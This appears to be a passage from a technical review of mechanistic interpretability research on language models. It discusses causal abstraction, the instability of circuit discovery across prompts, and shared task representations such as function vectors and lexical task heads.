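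This is the best evidence here that an abstraction can describe something real about a network. It doesn't settle the argument about unrestricted maps, because Huang and colleagues used only linear maps and did not check whether a contrived map with an equally good score would have predicted worse. Their method predicts whether an answer is right, but not what a wrong answer will be. Thomas Icard is an author of both this study and the philosophical reply it supports, so an independent replication would be useful.

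### Two inputs that are always equal

An explanation can pass every test on a set of inputs and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose a network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It copies $x_1$ into $x_3$ and $x_2$ into $x_4$, then outputs $x_3$, so the second input has no effect on the output. Suppose also that a researcher tests the network only on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the two inputs are equal.

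The proposed high-level model is a chain, $Y_1 \to Y_2 \to Y_3$, in which each variable copies the one before. The researcher aligns $Y_1$ with $x_2$, $Y_2$ with $x_3$, and $Y_3$ with the output. The chain and the network agree on both inputs when the researcher leaves $x_3$ alone, sets it to 0, or sets it to 1. The chain therefore looks like a valid abstraction, and it implies that $x_2$ causes the output. But on a third input, (1, 0), the chain predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

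Adding the condition "only when $x_1 = x_2$" would make every prediction correct, but the explanation would still be wrong about which variable causes the behaviour. To find the mistake, the researcher has to change $x_2$ while keeping $x_1$ fixed, which requires an input outside the original set.

A set of prompts can also fail to distinguish between two explanations of a model's behaviour. If the right answer to an indirect object question were always the first name in the sentence, a researcher could not tell whether the model selects the first name or the name that appears only once. Including prompts with the names in both orders separates the two explanations.

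For any explanation and any finite list of test inputs, someone could build a network that behaves as the explanation predicts on the whole list but differently on the next input. Every claim about new inputs therefore assumes that the network being studied isn't like that, which is more plausible when the mechanism is simple than when it is contrived.

### Who chooses the variables

*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that no formal method can justify the choice of variables, because causal inference starts only once someone has defined them. It cites the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's point that "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until we specify how a person's weight would change. "Does this attention head make the model truthful?" has the same problem, because someone has to decide what counts as truthful. "Helpful" and "helpful without creating legal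 risk for the company" are different variables, and no property of the network determines which one a researcher should study.

The essay applies this to alignment maps as well. Restricting them to linear functions avoids the triviality theorem, but the restriction is a modelling choice that people can justify only by looking at examples and judging whether the results make sense. To make this judgement reproducible, the essay proposes that researchers define each variable in ordinary language, use a language model to label texts by that definition, have people check a sample, and publish the whole procedure.

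Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put more trust in theory, particularly causal representation learning. Researchers in this field assume that a few hidden variables $\mathbf{c}$ generate the data $\mathbf{x}$ through an unknown function $g$, so that $\mathbf{x} = g(\mathbf{c})$, and study when $\mathbf{c}$ can be recovered from $\mathbf{x}$. Recovery is impossible without further assumptions, but with the right kind of variation in the data, a method can recover the variables up to an equivalence class, a set of answers that the evidence cannot distinguish. These answers often differ only in the order and scale of the variables.

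For example, one method learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. Provided its other assumptions hold, it can recover both sentiment and topic if some pairs differ in sentiment and others in topic, but it cannot separate the two if they always change together. This is the same problem as with the two equal inputs, except that here we know in advance from the theory what additional data would solve it.

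Joshi and colleagues also want the strength of a claim to match the evidence. If changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse more requests, a researcher can claim that the intervention increases refusals under the tested conditions. That result does not show that the layer contains the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive a new way of tricking the model.

The subjectivity essay rejects causal representation learning in a footnote, because that approach also requires assumptions about the form of the causal structure before any data are examined. Joshi and colleagues would agree that the assumptions come first, since they propose stating them and testing them where possible. The disagreement seems smaller than the essay's title suggests. People choose whether to ask about sentiment or about legal risk, and they can choose badly. But whether a method can separate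 sentiment from topic in a given set of texts is a mathematical question with a definite answer.

### Testing the tests on systems with known answers

If a fit can mislead, we need to know which measures of fit detect a bad explanation. Méloux and colleagues built simulated systems to test this. Besides ten main systems, they built six small cases in which a broken explanation either looks the same as a valid one in ordinary operation or fails only under particular interventions. They ran each metric 100 times on the valid explanation and 100 times on the broken one, then checked whether the scores differed significantly.

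Here too, only causal metrics were reliable, and not all of them.

| Metric | Broken explanations detected |
|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 2 of 6 |
| Causal abstraction error, without disturbing omitted parts | 4 of 6 |
| Causal abstraction error | 6 of 6 |

To compute causal abstraction error, their own metric, they set one or more high-level variables to random values and set the matching parts of the detailed system to values that translate to those high-level values. Sometimes they also add noise to the parts that the explanation leaves out. They then run both models, measure how far apart the results are, and average this distance over many interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs and uses only values that come from real inputs.

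The noise matters because an explanation that omits a component implies that the component has no effect. In the network with two equal inputs, the chain leaves out $x_1$, so it predicts that disturbing $x_1$ would not change the output, but it would. Noise can also push a system into states that never normally occur. In one of the six cases, this made the valid explanation look worse, and it took more interventions to distinguish it from the broken one with the metric.

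About 30 interventions were enough to detect the broken explanation in most of the systems tested. Rare errors take more tests to find. If an explanation is wrong on 1% of inputs, a researcher needs about 300 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In transformers that sorted longer and longer lists, the number of tests needed depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the network.

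The perfect score deserves some caution because the same researchers designed the metric and the cases. They acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived alignment map could still pass, although their maps assign each part of the system to at most one high-level variable, which makes a contrived one harder to construct.

### Checks for a proposed abstraction

A researcher who claims that a network uses a particular algorithm should be able to show the following.

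1. The alignment map is simple, and the researcher chose its form before seeing the scores. If only a complex map works, the claim should say so.
2. The same search does clearly worse on many copies of the network with random weights.
3. It also does worse with a rival algorithm that gives the same outputs.
4. The fit survives inputs of a new kind, such as unfamiliar names or another language, and not just new sentences built from familiar parts.
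5. The test inputs vary the proposed cause separately from anything that usually accompanies it.
6. Disturbing the components that the explanation omits does not change the result, and copying all the activations at the chosen site has an effect wherever copying one direction does.
7. Other people can apply the definition of each variable to new examples and mostly agree.
8. The explanation predicts something that the researcher did not use to find it, such as which answers will be wrong.

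The two-limit explanation of how models compare prices passes several of these checks. In Alpaca, using a linear map, it outperformed rival explanations and random rotations. In Llama-3, its variables helped predict mistakes about prices in an unfamiliar currency.

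## Why different prompts give different circuits

A researcher who tests a high-level model starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. In circuit discovery, a program first searches for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of the network's performance on a task, and a person then tries to work out what the circuit does. The program often finds a different circuit for the same task when the prompts change, sometimes even when the new prompts come from the same source as the old ones. This makes circuit discovery a less direct way to learn how the network performs a task than it would be if each task had one circuit.

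### How a program finds a circuit

Every component of a transformer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so each one has a connection to every component in earlier layers. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of these connections, and a discovery program searches for the ones that matter for a single task.

The program usually needs pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. In indirect object identification, a clean prompt might be "Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Sara". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Lisa" with another name, which removes the reason for answering "Sara".

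ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests one connection between model components at a time. It replaces the signal passing through that connection with the signal from the corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

When two connections deliver the same information, which one ACDC keeps depends on the order in which it tests them. It removes the first because the second is still enough, and then has to keep the second.

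Testing every connection separately is slow, so newer methods estimate all the effects together from gradients. The most widely used, EAP-IG, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps. Let $a^k$ be a number that one component sends to another at step $k$, and $g^k$ the rate at which the task score changes with that number. The number's importance is

$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k$$

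The method adds up these values for each connection, averages them over many prompts, and keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, object that this formula gives every step the same weight, even if the activation hardly moved during some of them. Their own method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the movement that took place:

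$$I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

For example, suppose an activation goes from 0 to 3 to 4, and the task score rises by 1 per unit of activation in the first step and by 5 per unit in the second. The score rises by 3 + 5 = 8 in total. CEAP gives 8, but EAP-IG gives 12. When Wu and colleagues drew several samples of 1,000 prompts from a larger set, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. Some of the instability in published circuits therefore comes from the scoring formula.

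### How researchers compare circuits

The usual measure of similarity is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share half of them, their overlap is 50/150, or about 0.33.

Faithfulness compares a circuit with the full model. If $M$ is a task score, such as the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, then

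$$\Phi = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}}(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})}{M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})}$$

To get $M_{\text{circuit}}$, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but fixes every connection outside the circuit at its value on the corrupted prompt. If the full model's score rises by 0.8 and the circuit's by 0.6, the faithfulness is 0.75.

This ratio can mislead on a single prompt. If the full model's score rises by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, even though the two increases differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found prompts on which faithfulness differed from its ideal value of 1 by as much as 20, and the extreme values usually came from prompts where the full model's score barely changed. They conclude that most of this variation is harmless.

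Researchers can also test transfer by finding a circuit on one kind of input and running it on another. Unlike overlap, transfer shows whether a difference between two circuits affects what they can do.

### Resampled and paraphrased prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) measured how much EAP-IG's circuits vary. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, and "greater than", in which the model must finish a phrase like "from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. One of the three ways they changed the data was the bootstrap, which redraws prompts from the original dataset, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.

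| Change between runs | Average overlap | Predictions that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 44% |
| Freshly generated prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The table probably doesn't show that redrawing the same prompts is more disruptive than rewriting them, which would be a strange result. On the indirect object task, Llama's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap but on 15% of fresh ones. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap. The bootstrap seems to have started from an existing dataset, while a separate generator produced the fresh prompts, so the two sets of prompts may have differed. The paraphrase row also leaves out subject-verb agreement, the task where Llama's circuits were least accurate.

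Comparing fresh and paraphrased prompts is more reliable when both figures come from the same model and task. For GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the overlap was 0.88 with fresh prompts and 0.89 with paraphrases, so rewording changed the circuit no more than new examples did.

However, many of these circuits were poor explanations. The search stopped as soon as some path joined the input to the output, which often left very few connections. In one comparison of methods, the instruction-tuned Llama's circuits for indirect objects had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on about 70% or more of prompts. GPT-2's agreement circuit had a single connection, so its overlap was a perfect 1. Overlap also depended on the method's settings, and for the same Llama model and task, overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.07 to 1.

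### One circuit for each prompt

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that circuits can depend heavily on a prompt's wording. They took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in several templates, and identified a circuit for each prompt separately. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between groups. They also found template-dependent circuits in the indirect-object and "greater than" tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

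Wu and colleagues cite the 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues as evidence that paraphrasing can change a circuit dramatically, but that study's table shows that paraphrasing had the smallest effect of the three changes. Averaging could explain most of this conflict, because Méloux and colleagues averaged each connection's score over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, whereas Wu and colleagues chose a circuit for each prompt.

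Suppose half of a dataset uses template A and half uses template B, and each template relies on 100 connections that the other doesn't use. Circuits from an A prompt and a B prompt then have an overlap of 0. Averaging over the dataset halves the scores of all 200 connections, but they still rank above the rest. A program that keeps the top 200 will find the same circuit in every new dataset with the same mixture, so the overlap between datasets is 1, even though each prompt uses only half of that circuit. The between-template variance in the law of total variance is still there, but comparing averages over the same mixture doesn't measure it.

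Averaging has this effect only if the paraphrases leave the mixture roughly unchanged. If they had turned every A prompt into a B prompt, the average circuit would have changed completely. The paraphrases in the 2025 study may therefore have been mild, or varied enough to cover the same templates as the originals.

Both groups studied indirect objects in GPT-2 small, and averaging is the most likely explanation there. It cannot fully explain the results for subject-verb agreement, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase that task at all. The two studies also used different scoring formulas and circuit sizes. A direct check would compute both single-prompt and averaged circuits from one set of paraphrases, using the same method.

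Wu and colleagues infer that a model uses redundant algorithms for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can list every template. They worry that editing a circuit to control a model could have unintended effects on other prompts. In one case, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs when they applied it to another.

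Training models to have few nonzero weights did not clearly solve the problem. Circuits from different templates overlapped more in these sparse models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may have been reusing the same few components for unrelated purposes.

### Prompt families

Single-prompt circuits are unlikely to be just noise, because they cluster by template and random errors would not. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found similar clusters, or "prompt families", with a method that does not use corrupted prompts.

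Their method, ACC++, asks why an attention head attends to a particular token. The head's score for attending from position $d$ to position $s$, before the scores become weights, is

$$\mathbf{x}_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,\mathbf{x}_s$$

where $\mathbf{x}_d$ and $\mathbf{x}_s$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and $\Omega$ is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The matrix can be split into pairs of directions. What one earlier component contributes along one direction is a candidate signal. ACC++ removes the most influential candidates until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold, and then repeats the process for the components that sent those signals.

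Franco and colleagues applied this to identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on which name came first, while Pythia's depended more on small changes of wording. The same heads received different signals in different clusters, which the researchers interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. When they translated the task, the models reused many components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language.

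This matters because two circuits could contain the same heads and still work differently. The evidence is strongest for what makes a head attend to a token. ACC++ selects signals for their effect on attention, not on the final answer, although disabling some of them often changed the models' performance too. The descriptions of the signals are also incomplete. A language model wrote these short descriptions, which passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 but only 31% in Gemma.

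### Two circuits for the same prompts

The same prompts can yield different circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 for identifying indirect objects. They used gradient descent to learn which connections to switch on. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for choosing the same connections.

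The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in either. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. Both circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, even with all other connections set to zero. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search to get 20 circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. They also found a circuit with three connections, and for each of the three they could find a good replacement circuit that didn't use it.

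Because the penalty made the circuits differ more, the 4.1% figure shows how different two successful circuits can be, not how much ordinary runs differ. Whether GPT-2 uses both circuits in normal operation is also unclear. Disabling the first circuit and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works properly only when other connections are off.

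A search that chooses among 32,000 connections also has a lot of freedom, so, like a very flexible alignment map, it may assemble a way of doing the task that the intact model does not use. The result is good evidence that finding one accurate circuit does not rule out another, but weaker evidence that the model runs many complete mechanisms in parallel.

### Changing only how common the words are

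Switching templates changes several things at once, such as the order of names and the distance between them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) wanted to vary prompts without changing the required computation, so in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* they varied token frequency, which is how often a token appears in the model's training text.

The main task is to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. The input is five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The model must output the target word. The words don't form a meaningful sentence. In the corrupted version, random words replace the repeated five, so there is no pattern to continue.

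Bayat Makou and colleagues drew all the words in a sequence from one of four frequency bands, which they matched for word length. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to the words' natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times on each condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), using new words each time, which produced 75 circuits. The four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band, but the smallest did so only 30% to 67% of the time, so its results are less informative.

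The evidence that the models have specialised circuits for rare and common words is weak. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4b, the average overlap was 0.39 within a band and 0.37 between bands. Most of the variation between circuits appeared even when word frequency stayed the same.

The circuits also transferred well. In Pythia-1.4b, a circuit was right 88% of the time on its own band and 86% on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise this with transfer efficiency:

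$$TE = \frac{\text{average accuracy gain on other bands}}{\text{accuracy gain on the circuit's own band}}$$

The gain is measured from a core of connections that appear in all five conditions. Adding one band's extra connections to Pythia-1.4b's core raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%. The paper describes the extra connections as those found in just one condition, but in every model the gains match the entire difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. The test may therefore have added everything outside the core, including connections that several bands share. That would make the high efficiency less surprising but would not affect the comparison of 88% with 86%.

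The core kept less of the full circuit's accuracy as models grew, falling from 71% in the smallest model to 14% in Pythia-1.4b. A looser core, of connections found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The connections that all conditions shared included most of the attention heads that earlier research had associated with copying.

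The average of 86% does not show that transfer was better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. Repeating the experiment with subject-verb agreement supports this explanation. In that task, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, and transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%.

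They also used interchange interventions, replacing the residual stream at the last position with its value from a sequence in another band. In the four larger models, this changed the output to the other sequence's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as swaps within a band did. This is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than the high rate suggests, because the best layer for the swap was the last or nearly the last in most of the models, where the state may already contain the finished answer. Two models that find the same word in different ways could pass such a test, and so could one model with two mechanisms.

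Frequency did affect timing. When Bayat Makou and colleagues translated the residual stream into predictions after each layer, the final prediction emerged later for rare words, at roughly 78% to 90% of the way through the network, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. They don't know why, but the same mechanism may take longer to produce a clear result for a rare word.

### A test with two different rules

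Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case with two mechanisms, to check that their method did not always report one. The first token of each prompt was a cue that determined whether the network had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised in training.

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small networks that differed only in their random starting values. Seven learned both rules, copying and memorisation. In six of those, disabling attention heads damaged copying but left the memorised answers intact, and disabling MLP blocks did the reverse. This showed that the rules used different components before any circuits had been identified. The seventh network did not separate the rules as cleanly, which suggests that retraining can change how a network divides a task among its components. They also cite a 2024 study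 by Tigges and colleagues, which followed circuits through the training of Pythia models and found that the algorithm stayed stable while the individual components fluctuated.

The table compares the six networks with the frequency experiment in Pythia-1.4b.

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Accuracy on the other circuit's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs on the same rule | 0.79 | 99.9% |
| One run on each rule | 0.21 | 58% |
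| Two runs on the same frequency band | 0.39 | about 89% |
| Runs on different frequency bands | 0.37 | 86% |

The 58% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between the test's two possible answers. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are as distinct as these.

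The control does not show that the test would detect two mechanisms that compete or partly overlap inside an ordinary language model. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this and several other limits. They studied one family of models, two tasks and only one kind of variation. ACDC made a single decision about each connection for all token positions, so it would miss two mechanisms that use the same connection at different positions. It would also miss mechanisms that differ only in which features they send along a connection. The smallest advantage on a circuit's own band that the test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

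There was a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, but it disappeared when they set disabled connections to zero instead of using values from corrupted prompts. They take this as a sign that the corruption procedure had caused the advantage. But setting connections to zero also left the three largest models barely able to do the task, so there was little advantage left to measure. A small real difference between the bands remains possible.

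### Scoring whole components or single connections

Suppose head A sends information to B, C and D, and ACDC selects only the connection from A to B. Connection-level scoring passes A's clean output to B and corrupted values to C and D. Component-level scoring passes A's clean output to all three because A is in the circuit, so its score includes the effects of two connections that ACDC left out.

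Component-level scoring raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4b's strict core by 85 percentage points, from about 12% to about 97%. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. A researcher who used only this scoring would think the core was almost complete and miss that most of its accuracy depended on connections outside it. Two circuits with the same components but different connections would also get identical scores.

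Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend connection-level scoring as the main measure, which is right for claims about particular connections. The component-level score instead measures whether the components are enough when they can communicate freely, and in the largest model they nearly were. If the same components perform the same functions through interchangeable connections, the list of components may be the more stable description, as long as nobody presents it as a complete account of how they connect.

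### One mechanism or several

How much two circuits overlap doesn't show whether they are different mechanisms. Chen and colleagues found two circuits for a single task that overlapped by 4%, while the circuits for two rules known to be different overlapped by 21%. The models and search methods differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but there is no threshold of overlap below which we can safely conclude that two circuits do different things.

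Variation between runs is a problem for Wu and colleagues' proposal to define a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Two ACDC runs on the same frequency band in Pythia-1.4b found circuits that shared only about half their connections. If every difference between circuits marked a new task, copying common words would count as a different task on each run.

Testing whether a circuit transfers between prompt templates is a better test, particularly when combined with disabling selected connections. If two templates use different mechanisms, a circuit from one should do badly on the other, and disabling the connections found only in one template's circuit should harm performance on that template much more than on the other. Several runs on each template would show how much of the difference is noise. By this standard, the evidence from token frequency favours a single mechanism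 that ACDC recovers in many forms.

Templates are a harder case. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuits for their prompt families transfer to one another. The failed attempt to encourage plural verbs is only one example. Even good transfer would not show whether the connections carry the same signals, because the test keeps a connection open whatever signal it carries.

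An interchange intervention on the signal could distinguish the two readings. In the indirect-object task, a researcher could find the directions that carry the identity of the repeated name in one template, then replace their values with those from prompts in another template, at a point before the model computes the answer. If both templates use the same variable in the same form, the output should change as predicted. If the swap works within each template but fails between them, the model has at least two ways of encoding that name, even if the same attention heads handle both.

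## Shared task representations behind prompt-dependent success

A task representation is an internal state that encodes which task a prompt calls for, rather than the answer. "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" call for the same task in very different ways. If both prompts produce the same task representation, one high-level variable could explain a model's behaviour under either. The earliest evidence instead suggested that each style of prompt has its own mechanism.

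### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for task representations in models whose prompts convey the task only through solved examples. Given "hot: cold; big: small" and a new word, a model has to infer that it should give the antonym. Their method has four steps.

1. Run the model on many antonym prompts that it answers correctly, and record the average output of each attention head at the last token.
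2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows how words and answers are related.
3. Replace one head's output on the shuffled prompts with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for many tasks and choose the set of heads, $\mathcal{A}$, with the largest average effect.

The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the chosen heads' average outputs on that task:

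$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network can make a model perform the task without examples. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, vectors from ten heads raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Todd and colleagues counted only words that the model got right when it had ten examples, so 57.5% is roughly the share of its ability that the vector restores. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55% of the time with it.

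In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) applied the method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They replaced the instruction with text that didn't describe the task, instead of shuffling examples. The resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the 20 most influential heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had only 4 in common in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average, so the overlap is well above chance but still small.

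Davidson and colleagues concluded that instructions and examples trigger partly overlapping mechanisms but don't produce a common task representation through function vectors. They acknowledged that another method might still find a common representation.

The comparison prompts may have hidden something that both styles share. If we shuffle the capitals in a list of countries and their capitals, the prompt still shows that every answer is a city. A head that carries "the answer is a city" will already be active, so restoring its normal output will have little effect and the method will miss it.

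### Decoding attention heads into words

Yang and colleagues, whose work on the Japan prompt began this discussion, chose heads by the words that the heads' outputs correspond to. They studied 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on 17 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, plurals, translations, capitals and the makers of products. Most of their detailed results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The logit lens translates a head's output into words by applying the model's last matrix directly to that output instead of to the final residual stream. This gives the tokens that the head would promote if nothing else intervened. On prompts about capitals, the output of one head in layer 16 decodes to words like "cities" and "towns", whether the prompts contain an instruction or examples. On prompts about the makers of products, it decodes to "companies".

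For each task, Yang and colleagues wrote a list of words that describe it. The list for capitals includes "city", "capital" and their variants. A lexical task head is one whose ten highest-scoring tokens include at least one listed word on at least 10% of the prompts in a given style. A retrieval head meets the same thresholds for the right answer, such as "Tokyo".

On prompts the model answered correctly, the two styles shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads. The 10% threshold is lenient, and an instruction often contains the listed word, so a head that merely copied "city" from the prompt could qualify. But copying cannot explain why heads also qualify when the prompt contains only pairs like "England: London".

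This is compatible with the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found, because the two studies selected heads by different criteria. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lexical task heads are mostly different from the heads that produce function vectors. The model therefore seems to have at least two kinds of task representation, one of which depends much more on prompt style.

### Patching a task into a bare prompt

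To test whether the shared heads do the same job in both styles, Yang and colleagues patched their activations into prompts that don't specify a task, such as "Japan:". They used each head's average activation over many prompts about capitals, so that the patch would carry the task rather than a particular city. They multiplied this average by a scaling factor to strengthen the signal.

Averages from instructions and from examples had similar effects on accuracy. As a control, the researchers patched the same heads with averages from a related task, using prompts such as "The currency used in Japan is". These averages did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share many lexical task heads. The effect therefore depends on the information the heads carry, not just on which heads are active.

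This is good evidence for the two-step account of "Tokyo", but the patches recovered anywhere from about 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues therefore describe lexical task representations as a partial mechanism.

The scaling factor complicates the result a little, since a large factor can push the network into states that no ordinary prompt produces. In a separate experiment, amplifying heads that decode to "Python" by a moderate factor made the model write Python 90% of the time when it was completing JavaScript code. In one example, a factor of 6 produced Python code inside JavaScript comments, and a factor of 10 produced only the word "Python" over and over.

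### Shared representations that have little effect

Finding the same representation under two kinds of prompt doesn't show that it produces the answers. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for seven concepts, including antonyms and plurals, across open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. For the same concept, the vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular.

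They then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts involved the same concept, whatever the format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In Llama-3.1 8B, only one of the top 20 heads by this measure was also among the top 20 by causal effect.

One experiment on the 70-billion-parameter Llama shows how the two vectors differ. The prompt mixed examples of antonyms and translations into French, then gave the word "salty". Without intervention, the model favoured the beginning of a French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows the largest change in probability after adding each antonym vector.

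| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | Start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The concept vector was more consistent than the function vector, but it had little effect on prompts without examples, where the model had no antonym task to strengthen. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only adjust one that is already present.

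Lexical task heads do better by this standard, because they are shared by two prompt styles and can also start a task in a bare prompt. It is less clear whether they would be equally stable between open questions and multiple choice, which is a larger change than rewording a question. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found that on the best-performing tasks, function vectors from one wording lost less than 10 points of accuracy on other wordings.

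### The Bluesmobile and competing tasks

The Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, is a Dodge. When prompted for the car's maker, the model sometimes named the film instead. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the task signal for "give the company" being too weak to overcome the name's association with the film, which is stronger than its association with the manufacturer.

A second kind of failure comes from examples that suggest another task. Given the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America". The Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so the second example fits "give the country" at least as well as "give the producer".

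A simple scoring model shows how both failures could arise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the name alone gives "The Blues Brothers" a score of 5, "Dodge" 3 and "America" 2. The producer signal adds its strength to the score for "Dodge", the country signal adds its strength to the score for "America", and the model outputs the answer with the highest total.

| Prompt | Producer signal | Country signal | The Blues Brothers | Dodge | America |
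|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 | 0 | 5 | **6** | 2 |
| Weak | 1 | 0 | **5** | 4 | 2 |
| Ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | **6** |
| Ambiguous, with the producer signal strengthened | 4 | 4 | 5 | **7** | 6 |

Without a country signal, the answer changes from the film to "Dodge" when the producer signal rises past 2. Two wordings with producer signals of 1.9 and 2.1 would give different answers, even though the model processes them almost identically. Someone who saw only the answers might think the model was behaving randomly.

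Several measurements fit this account. Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more lexical task heads than prompts it got wrong, and the heads' outputs were larger on average. Ambiguous prompts tended to activate fewer heads for the producer task than clear prompts did, and to activate the country heads more strongly.

Adding solved examples also increased the number of active heads and the size of their outputs. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy correlated positively with at least one of these. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because extra examples could improve accuracy in some other way and strengthen the heads as a side effect.

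The repair experiment is more informative. Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with amplified averages from successful prompts. This fixed what they call "a portion" of the failures. As the signal grew stronger, more retrieval heads decoded to the right answer and their contribution to its logit increased. We would expect this if the task heads' output determines which attribute the retrieval heads extract.

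They also tried three two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. Strengthening the heads for both steps recovered 12% to 50% of performance.

Some of the ambiguous prompts are not really cases of prompt sensitivity, because changing the examples also changed which tasks fit them. In one test, the model had to choose the even number from a pair. It was right 94% of the time after the examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, but never after [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4. In the second set, the even number always comes first, so "choose the first" fits equally well. The 0% score shows that a competing task can completely displace the intended one, but a person could easily have made the same choice.

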